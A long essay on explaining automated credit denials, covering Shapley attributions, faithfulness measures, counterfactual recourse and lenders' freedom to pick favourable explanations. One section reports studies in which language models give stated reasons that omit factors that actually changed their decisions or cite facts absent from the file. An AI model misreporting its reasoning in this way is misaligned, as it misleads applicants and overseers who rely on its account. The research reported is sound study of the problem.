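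Suppose the software uses only the applicant's file and four copies, each with one fault removed. The linear formula that fits these five scores gives 4 to utilization, 4 to history, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. Each weight correctly measures the effect of removing that fault alone. But the weights add up to 13.5, so the formula predicts a score of −12 for a clean file, while version 1 gives −8. The two scores differ because the formula counts the joint 4 points twice. If the software instead gives equal importance to all 16 possible combinations of the four faults, the weights for history and utilization fall to 2 each. The size of the neighbourhood, which is a setting, therefore determines whether utilization ranks first or last in this example.

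Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, rejected this kind of local fit for denial notices. A notice compares a denied applicant with an approved one, and if the two differ greatly, a linear formula fitted around the denied applicant may be very inaccurate for the approved one.

They used Shapley values instead. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players who may achieve more together than separately. For a credit score, the players are the factors and the winnings are the difference in score. The share of factor *k* is

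*φₖ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*K*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*K*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*K* is the full set of factors, |*K*| is how many there are, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *k*, including the empty group. The value *v*(*S*) is what the group achieves without the others, so the second bracket is what *k* adds by joining. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *k*. With four factors, for example, history comes first and utilization second in 2 of the 24 orderings, and the formula gives 1! × 2! / 4! = 1/12. The result is the average, over every ordering, of what *k* adds to the factors before it.

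Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, players who contribute identically must get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing.

Anyone who uses the formula still has to define *v*(*S*) for a model that expects every input. The popular SHAP method, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, uses the model's average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known, and this average takes a lot of computing. In Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi proposed in 2020, the factors in *S* take the applicant's values and all the others take the reference profile's. If *x* is the applicant, *r* the reference profile and *f* the model's score, then

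*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x* on the factors in *S*, *r* on the rest) − *f*(*r*)

This requires only running the model once for each combination, which is 16 runs for four factors, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty factors manageable.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later applied for a patent on their procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues. In this procedure, the lender groups related inputs into factors it can describe to an applicant. It then chooses a reference profile the model would approve, computes each factor's Baseline Shapley share of the gap in log-odds between the applicant and that profile, and names the factors with the largest shares.

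The paper's worked example shows why the grouping matters. The bank's researchers simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten inputs and trained a neural network to forecast default. They set the cutoff at a 25% risk and used a favourable reference profile with a risk of 1.6%. One denied applicant had a forecast risk of 86%. When the researchers treated the ten inputs separately, two measures of late payment had the largest shares of the gap, 31% and 29%, and the age of the applicant's credit history came third with 27%. A two-reason notice would have given the same reason twice. After they combined three measures of late payment into one factor, it accounted for 76% and credit age came second with 30%. (Balances and utilization had small negative shares, which is why these two exceed 100%.)

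Grouping also avoids scoring impossible files. Baseline Shapley builds files that mix the applicant's values with the reference profile's. If the inputs were treated separately, one of these files would show two accounts seriously late in the past six months but none in the past twelve. No such file would appear in the training data, so the model's score for it means little.

The lender has to group the inputs before it computes the shares. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out, a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model adds 6 points only when three faults occur together. If the lender treats the faults separately, each gets 2 points. If it groups two of them, the group and the third fault get 3 points each, so the group receives 3 points rather than 4. A lender that runs standard software on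 single inputs and adds up the results afterwards could therefore put its reasons in the wrong order.

Nair and colleagues also want the model's predictions to follow sensible rules. For example, more late payments should never lower the predicted risk of default. They constrained their neural network to follow such rules, and it performed slightly better on new data than an unconstrained one. Without the constraint, an accurate notice might have to give a reason that makes no sense.

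### The applicant's two reasons

For this applicant, we treat each of the four features as a separate factor and use a clean file as the reference profile. The gap to explain is 1.5 − (−8) = 9.5.

Delinquency adds 3 in every ordering, and inquiries add 2.5. High utilization adds 4 in the 12 of 24 orderings where the short history comes before it and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 2. The short history also averages 2 by the same reasoning, and the four shares add up to 9.5. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

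| Factor | Share of the gap | On a two-reason notice? | Score if she corrected only this entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | Yes | −1.5 | Denied |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | Yes | −1 | Denied |
| Short history | 2 | No | −2.5 | Approved |
| High utilization | 2 | No | −2.5 | Approved |

The lender calculated her score correctly, and both factors named in the notice raised it. If both were removed, she would score −4 and get the loan, but if she corrected only one of those entries, version 1 would still deny her. The bureau's mistake is in her utilization, which the notice gives her no reason to check.

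### Should the lender split a joint effect?

The best argument for splitting the 4 points between history and utilization is that if the lender credited the full amount to both, as the narrow LIME fit did, its explanation would add up to 13.5 points when the gap is only 9.5. Nothing in the formula makes either factor more responsible than the other, so equal shares are the natural choice.

Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a rationale for the arithmetic, but they argue that it supports the choice of reasons only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. Regulation B does not require that reading. The notice contains no quantities, so counting an effect twice would not overstate any total on it.

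The argument against splitting rests on the notice's purpose. The 2022 circular, quoting a 1976 Senate report, said a borrower could use the notice to improve her credit or to get a lender to rectify a mistake based on bad information. Both uses favour naming the entries whose correction would change her score most, history and utilization at 4 points each. Halving the effect pushes both entries down the list, even though removing either one would eliminate the full 4 points.

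Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can also fail, as a reverse example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose a different formula adds the 4 points only once, whether the applicant has a short history, high utilization, or both. The applicant has both, so her score is still 1.5. Correcting either one alone would not change her score, because the other would keep the penalty in place. A ranking by individual effects would therefore give both factors 0 and omit the largest penalty in her score.

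Baseline Shapley again gives history and utilization 2 each, and all four shares are the same as under version 1. Yet correcting the utilization entry wins approval under one formula and changes nothing under the other. Even if the lender printed the exact shares on her notice, she could not tell from them whether the correction would get her approved.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and no general rule seems to settle it. For this applicant, the lender can name every factor, because version 1 has only four and that does not exceed the number the CFPB considers helpful. An entry whose correction reverses the denial also seems to be a principal reason for it, although the interpretation never defines that term. A lender with fifty inputs cannot list them all, but it could treat a strongly interacting pair as one factor. Here, that would put "short history with high utilization"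 first with 4 points. However, Nair and colleagues group inputs that measure much the same thing, and these two do not.

### Whom to compare her with

A clean file is only one possible reference profile. Each of the following would pass version 1's cutoff of −2, and each gives a different set of shares:

| Faults in the reference profile | Its score | Delinquency | Inquiries | History | Utilization |
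|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Short history, high utilization | −4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delinquency, inquiries, short history | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Delinquency, inquiries, high utilization | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and method, and the shares add up exactly to the gap. Yet depending on the row, a two-reason notice could list delinquency and inquiries, history and utilization, or only one factor because the others contribute nothing.

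Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the cutoff, because a denial notice should explain why the lender did not approve this person. The first of the CFPB's example methods likewise compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Under version 1, the approved applicants nearest the cutoff score −2.5. All of them have a delinquency and recent inquiries, but none has both a short history and high utilization. Compared with them, the applicant falls short only in having both, the pair that the clean-file comparison left off her notice. Changing the reference profile would help her more than abandoning Shapley values.

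The Wells Fargo example shows how much a distant reference profile can distort an explanation. A second denied applicant in that paper had a forecast risk of 29%, just above the 25% cutoff. On the log-odds scale, she was 0.22 above the cutoff and 3.24 above the reference profile. The procedure attributed 59% of her gap from the reference profile to the age of her credit history and 36% to inquiries. These shares fairly describe how she differed from an excellent applicant, but she needed to close only about 7% of that gap to be approved.

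References near the cutoff also have drawbacks. Nair and colleagues, who discuss several choices without recommending one, note that a lender estimates the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain. If every applicant gets her own nearest approved profile, the lender may also struggle to explain to two customers why it compared them with different people. In version 1, the applicant has more than one nearest approved profile, because removing either the short history or the high utilization is enough for approval. One option they describe is to restrict the comparison to things the applicant can change more easily. That would probably select utilization, since she can pay down a card but cannot make her accounts older. By luck, it would also lead her to the bureau's mistake.

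Models whose scores jump suddenly are another difficulty. For someone with a short history, utilization just above the lender's threshold for "high" lowers the score by 4 points, while utilization just below it has no effect, so two nearly identical people can get very different scores. Nair and colleagues consider such a rule impossible to justify to applicants, and they make a milder form of this criticism of methods that combine many decision trees. The CFPB's interpretation requires only that the stated reason be the real one, which it would be here.

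A lender can also average over several reference profiles, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes, but it must choose the weights. Suppose this lender mixes the clean file with the profile that has only a delinquency and inquiries. History and utilization rank above inquiries once the second profile has more than a fifth of the weight, and above delinquency as well once it has more than a third. The paper cautions that an exact sum does not show that the choice of reference was appropriate.

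This leaves a lender free to run the calculation in several ways and send the least awkward reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that ambiguity in explanations lets companies pick ones that are hard to contest. An examiner could detect this only by reproducing the notice, but replaying the decision reproduces only the score and the denial. To reproduce the reasons, such as "delinquency" and "recent inquiries", the examiner also needs the reference profile, the grouping of inputs and the number of reasons the lender chose to give.

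## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular input. An examiner who reproduced the applicant's notice would know that the lender had followed its own procedure, but could still doubt whether "delinquency" and "recent inquiries" describe what version 1 did with her file.

People can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. The applicant entered her income on the lender's form, so a notice that blamed "insufficient income" would sound reasonable to almost anyone, but it would be false because version 1 does not use income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes a faithful attribution as one that shows what the model does, which may differ from what a person would do with the same information.

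A faithful explanation can also describe a bad model. Suppose another lender's model adds 5 points for anyone who applies after midnight, because of a quirk in its training data. If those points cause a denial, "time of application" is an accurate reason, even if the model forecasts default badly. An accurate notice can also name a factor that the lender had no right to use, so faithfulness does not make a decision fair. Nor does it guarantee useful advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when several rules would each deny a request on their own, fixing only the problem that the explanation cites does not change the outcome.

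### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and seeing how the score changes. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established measures. In the formulas below, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the applicant's file *x*.

Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity in 2019. It measures how badly an attribution's shares predict changes in the score:

infidelity = E[ ( *φ*·*I* − [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ] )² ]

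Here *I* is a change to the file, *φ*·*I* is the drop in score that the attribution predicts for that change, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. E is the average over all the changes tried. In the simplest version, each change removes one fault, so the predicted drop is that fault's share.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two measures in 2020, for text. They ignore the sizes of the shares and test only the list of factors that an explanation names:

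sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only the named factors kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with the named factors removed)

Despite the name, a lower sufficiency value is better, because it means the named factors alone nearly reproduce the score. For comprehensiveness, higher is better, since a high value shows that the score falls a long way when those factors are removed.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses an invented model with four inputs, but version 1 shows the same thing. Take three ways of handling the 4 points that a short history and high utilization add together. The narrow LIME fit credited the full 4 to both, and the Shapley calculation gave each of them 2. A third explanation could give all 4 to utilization, on the view that her history was already short when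 she ran up the cards. Each explanation then names its two largest factors:

| Joint 4 points | Two factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credited in full to both | History, utilization | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Split equally | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| All to utilization | Utilization, delinquency | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

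In the second row, the equal split predicts that removing the short history would lower her score by 2, but the real drop is 4. The same is true of utilization, and the other two predictions are exact, so infidelity, the mean squared error, is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. A file with only a delinquency and inquiries scores −2.5, which is 4 below her score of 1.5. A file without either scores −4, which is 5.5 below her score.

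Each of the three explanations ranks first on one measure, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank them in opposite orders. Every number in the table is exact, so more careful measurement would not resolve the disagreement. The winner on infidelity also depends on which changes are tested. If they include all 16 combinations of faults, rather than one fault at a time, the three explanations score 4, 2 and 4, and the equal split wins.

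### Choosing a measure by its use

Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which measure is correct. An explanation is accurate or inaccurate only as a claim about the model, and a bare list of factors doesn't state its claim. "Delinquency, recent inquiries" could mean that her score depended heavily on those two entries, which is what comprehensiveness measures, or that those entries were enough to produce the score, which is what sufficiency measures. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that the measures differ in which altered files they compare, what counts as a good result and how they combine the results. They propose justifying those choices by the explanation's form, the rules on what it must disclose and the purposes of the disclosure.

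Suppose the applicant's notice is meant to tell her which faults were enough to have her application denied. No two faults are enough, since even a delinquency and inquiries together score only −2.5, which version 1 would approve. Three faults can be enough, but only if they include both the short history and the high utilization. The notice would therefore have to mention utilization. Yet the explanation that ranks best in the sufficiency column is the only one in the table that omits it, because that column measures points rather than decisions and allows only two reasons.

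If the purpose is instead to help her find errors, infidelity with one change at a time suits it well, because an explanation scores well on it by predicting what each correction would do. This measure ranks history and utilization highest for version 1. But it would assign both zero under the reverse formula from Shanklin and colleagues, where either fault alone is enough to keep the whole penalty.

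The argument holds up, but it is more useful for ruling measures out than for choosing one. Someone who knows the purpose still has to decide how many reasons to allow and whether to count points or decisions. A lender could also pick whichever purpose makes its existing notices look good, so an examiner should want the purpose and the measure in writing before seeing any results.

### Tools that disagree about the same decision

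*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares four tools' explanations of the same prediction, made by a model with 12 inputs for one person in an income dataset. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the importance, while a tool called DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. Eight inputs appeared in both tools' top ten, but in a different order. LIME ranked whether the borrower owns a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings cover many borrowers, and the two tools' results could be closer or further apart for any one borrower. Order still matters a great deal for a notice that has room for four reasons.

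Some of this disagreement is harmless because the tools measure different things. LIME and Shapley values gave different shares for the applicant, but both described version 1 correctly. Agreement between tools would not prove much either. Bordt and colleagues trained a tumour classifier that was 96% accurate, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart, so a reader could not have used them to spot the useless model.

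The tools that lenders buy have had less outside testing. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) evaluated products from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, ran the study with the two Stanford professors and released a first version in April 2022 (FinRegLab, 2022). The study covered two uses that matter under US lending law: writing reasons for individual denials, and finding which factors drive differences between demographic groups. The criteria were fidelity (much the same as faithfulness), consistency and usability.

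FinRegLab concluded that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could make their use more consistent. That is too general to help a lender choose a product for its notices. The study's short version, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, is more specific about fairness. It reports that automated searches for less discriminatory models could improve fairness, but dropping the features that a tool had linked to a disparity did not. Evidently, a lender can correctly identify what drives a disparity and still not fix it by removing those features.

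Since then, Zest AI (2025) has published an experiment that it says validates the accuracy of the denial reasons its product gives. Zest AI sells that product and uses the same paper to argue against rival methods, so the result needs outside confirmation. An independent repeat of the 2022 tests on the current versions of these tools would be much more useful.

### When the explainer and the applicant want different things

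Having several explanation tools helps an engineer debug a model, since each may reveal a different fault. Bordt and colleagues argue that this variety becomes a problem when whoever gives an explanation and whoever receives it have opposed interests. A rejected applicant may want grounds for a challenge, while the bank would rather give her reasons she cannot challenge.

They start from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable explanation is wrong because another is right. The bank chooses the explanation tool, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every person, each a different set of changes that would have reversed the prediction. A bank can pick the one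 that suits it without saying anything false. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

The applicant's lender has the same freedom. It can keep utilization off a two-reason notice just by choosing a clean file as the reference profile.

A lender could be required to fix its explanation method before any applications arrive, including the tool, its settings, the grouping of inputs, the rule for choosing a reference profile and the number of reasons. This would prevent it from tailoring the reasons to a particular complaint. The lender could store these choices with the model version and lodge a fingerprint of them with an outside party, as it does for its decision records. An examiner could then check the reasons on a notice as easily as the score.

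Bordt and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that explanations would still depend on the exact model. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give different explanations for the same prediction. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another. A lender with several models that predict about equally well could therefore choose the one with the most convenient explanations.

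This gap is real but much narrower. A lender can change the reference profile for one awkward applicant without affecting anything else, but changing the model affects every applicant and the forecasts the lender relies on. A bad method is the bigger risk, because a method chosen in advance applies to everyone. If this lender committed to comparing applicants with a clean file and giving two reasons, every applicant with the same four faults would get a notice that omits utilization.

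Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can run files through the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for someone looking for discrimination, but it doesn't help the applicant, who cannot run the model and has only the notice. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce the explanations. The lender would then no longer choose the explanation method, provided the intermediary had enough access to the model.

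### Reasons written by a language model

The tools discussed so far calculate an explanation from the model's behaviour. A language model asked to explain a decision only generates more text, so researchers have to test whether that text matches what caused the decision.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that changes one thing in the prompt and, if the decision changes, checks whether the explanation mentions it. In its example, a model judges that Jordan, who stayed late at work, wanted to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, the model judges that Jordan wanted credit. A faithful explanation of the new judgment would mention the secrecy.

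Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this kind of test to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion from the user, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a loan officer who reads only the final answer would miss most of them.

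These percentages may understate how often the models' reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to recheck a step and find a mistake, and its working would then accurately describe the corrected step. The percentages also depend on how researchers score the answers. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

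In a loan decision, a factor that the model leaves out of its explanation may be one that the lender must not use. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Their software made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It then looked for differences that changed decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

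Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one of those cases, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one. The effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the altered versions may differ in more ways than intended.

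Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, studied the reasons models give for denying mortgages. They gave four small open models 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. Each model received every application twice, once with details of a neighbourhood with a large minority population and once with details of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The models chose their reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report.

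One model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate, so a check of its decisions would have found little wrong. But among applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. "Other" gives an applicant nothing to check or correct. Telling the models to be fair and unbiased made this gap more common.

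A finance-adapted model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history in 52.6% of such denials for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, compared with 45.9% for the matching White ones. The gap is troubling, and so are both rates, because the prompt contained no credit history and the model was therefore citing something absent from the file in about half of these cases. A lender that copied this reason into a notice would break the rule that reasons must reflect factors it actually considered. The models in this study were small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had less information than a real underwriter would, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood.

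Similar errors occur outside lending. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second set showed no clear effect. On financial data, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that language models' accounts of whether an input raised or lowered their predictions matched SHAP only slightly more than half the time, which is little better than guessing, although SHAP is itself an imperfect standard.

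The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with other language models as the observers. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

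gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains from 11% to about 37%. They also helped observers more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

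These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can correctly report the main factors and still omit one that changes 3% of decisions. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. A bank can average over thousands of explanations to understand a model's general behaviour, but a rejected borrower gets only one and cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

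All of these models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may do better. For now, a lender would be unwise to use a language model's own account of its decision as the reasons on a notice. The lender could safely use a language model to put reasons calculated from a scoring model into clear English, since an employee could check the wording against the calculation.

### Models that people can read

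A lender can avoid much of this trouble by using a model simple enough to read. Bauer and colleagues give linear and logistic regression as standard examples, in which each input has a visible weight. Version 1 is also simple enough to read. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to leave less room for manipulation, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the two sides have opposing interests.

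The usual objection to simple models is that they forecast less accurately, and Bauer and colleagues accept that complex ones often do better. The size of the difference in lending is less clear. Nair and colleagues built a constrained neural network that lost no accuracy, but they used simulated customers, and even that network is difficult to read. A lender can measure the difference by fitting both kinds of model to the same past loans and comparing their forecasts on later ones. Until it has done so, better accuracy is a weak reason to use a model it cannot explain.

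Switching to a simpler model can also change the reasons applicants get. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the loan's interest rate and a past default were leading predictors in a logistic regression but ranked twelfth and sixteenth in the more complex model. A borrower with a past default might therefore see it listed as a reason on a notice from one model and not the other, and each notice could be faithful to its own model.

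A readable model also doesn't settle which reasons to put on a short notice. Version 1 is very simple, yet three measures gave three different pairs of reasons for the applicant. The lender could instead send her the whole sum, with each entry from her file next to the points it added. This would be completely faithful on any measure, and it would show her the words "high utilization" next to the 4 points that lost her the loan.

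## Counterfactual explanations and advice on what to change

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant which changes to her inputs would have produced a different decision. If the lender sent her the model's full calculation instead, she would still have to work that out herself. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made an influential case for such explanations. In its example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. The lender can find this figure by running altered versions of the application through its model, however complex the model is, and the applicant doesn't need to know how the model works.

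### Finding the nearest approved file

Many altered files would usually win approval, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the real file. Their search solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real file, *x′* the altered one, *f* the model's score, *y′* the target score and *d* a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes distance from the real file. The software finds the best *x′* for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

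The answer depends heavily on *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the median value of feature *k*. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on one scale. Adding up plain differences, rather than squared ones, tends to give answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

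"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" tests several ways of measuring the distance between a person's original data and the changed data. The test used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one student with a below-average prediction, it searched for changes that would bring the prediction up to average. With ordinary squared distance, the student needed to raise their grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and their exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. With the distance the paper recommends, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score had to rise to 34.9.

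Even a sensible distance measure can give arbitrary answers, because it depends on the lender's other customers. Version 1 uses yes-or-no features, whose median absolute deviation is almost always zero, so the lender would have to measure the quantities behind them. Suppose a "short" history means under three years and "high" utilization means above 50%, and the applicant has two years of history and 80% utilization. She is one year and 30 percentage points from the thresholds. If the deviations among this lender's customers are four years and 20 points, her distances are 0.25 and 1.5, and the nearest approved file has a longer history. At a lender with mostly young customers, the deviation for history might be half a year. The same applicant's distance on history would then be 2, and the nearest approved file would have lower utilization instead.

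### One denial and three true explanations

There are 15 ways to remove one or more of the applicant's four faults, and 13 of them would get her the loan. The exceptions are removing only the delinquency and removing only the inquiries. Three of the 13 contain no unnecessary change:

| Change | New score | What she would have to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilization | −2.5 | Pay down her cards, if the bureau's figure were right | Weeks, if she has the money |
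| Longer history | −2.5 | Wait | A year, with the threshold above |
| No delinquency and no recent inquiries | −4 | Wait, and apply for no other credit | Until the lender stops counting both, perhaps years |

All three are true, so a lender that discloses only one influences what she does next. If it names her short history, she will probably wait a year. If it names the delinquency and the inquiries, she may blame her own conduct and stop applying for credit elsewhere, which would benefit the lender by keeping her away from competitors. Only the first row would lead her to check her card statements, where she could find the bureau's mistake.

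*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses this problem as "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Requiring a company to give the smallest change would not prevent this, because the company also chooses how to measure the size of a change. This lender could disclose all three explanations on half a page, but a model with fifty inputs may have thousands.

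### From explanation to recourse

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still give someone no recourse, meaning no way to do better next time. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam and learns that answering A to question 3 and B to question 6 would have earned a pass. Knowing this will hardly help the student with next week's exam.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into an optimization problem of its own:

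minimize cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

The action *a* is a set of changes to the file *x*, and *A*(*x*) contains only the changes open to this person. For example, she cannot change her age, and her level of education can rise but not fall. For a linear model, the software either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. Most explanation tools cannot give such a proof, because their searches can miss an action that exists.

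Ustun and colleagues fitted a series of models to data on 30,000 credit-card customers, varying a setting that controls how many features a model uses. The setting made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to recourse, and some models left people with no way to get approved. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest recording recent defaults instead. Version 1 could have the same fault. If the lender counted a delinquency forever, the applicant's score could never fall below −5. If the lender also moved its cutoff to −5.5, she could never get a loan there, even if it published the formula.

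In another experiment, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult rejected by the resulting model would have had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 for a model trained on all ages. The suggested changes could also be odd. For a typical 28-year-old, the list from the model trained on all ages included going from zero to one payment 60 to 89 days late and raising card utilization from 35.89% to 36.63%. The software could change everything except age and number of dependants, so it treated these changes as feasible, which is why someone who knows about credit has to set the limits.

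Limiting counterfactuals to features a person is able to change can also hide the reason for a decision. In the law-school test, counterfactuals found with the recommended distance changed black students' race to white as well as raising their exam scores, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A recourse tool would treat race as fixed and recommend only a higher exam score. Huang and Grote argue more generally that the features useful for contesting a decision tend to be ones people cannot easily change. A company therefore shouldn't expect one counterfactual both to help people contest a decision and to advise them on what to change.

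### Changing the score without changing the risk

Suppose the applicant's utilization really is 80%, and she opens a second card with the same limit as her existing credit. Her utilization halves to 40%, the 4 points disappear, and version 1 lowers its forecast risk from 82% to 8%. But she still owes the same amount and has the same income, so there is little reason to think she has become ten times safer. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which dummy card accounts raise a credit score without making repayment more likely.

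*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which is a change in the model's prediction, from improvement, which is a change in the outcome the model predicts. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses symptoms to screen visitors for Covid. An infected visitor who took cough drops could be admitted but would still be infected.

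König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, set out the difference as two conditions that a recommended action could have to meet. For a loan, these are:

causal recourse: P(approved | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*

improvement-focused recourse: P(repays | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*

The notation do(*a*) means that the person takes action *a* and its effects spread to her other features. The number *t* is the probability of success the adviser wants to reach. Each method chooses the easiest action that passes its test. The second card would pass the first test but probably fail the second.

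In 2022 König and colleagues argued that a lender that guarantees approval for actions like this commits itself to misjudging people. Without a guarantee, borrowers may make the effort for nothing, because the advice can stop working when the lender retrains its model. This is a good argument against recommending the second card, but a weaker one for hiding that the card would work, because a model that can be gamed this way has a flaw that borrowers and regulators may want to know about. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

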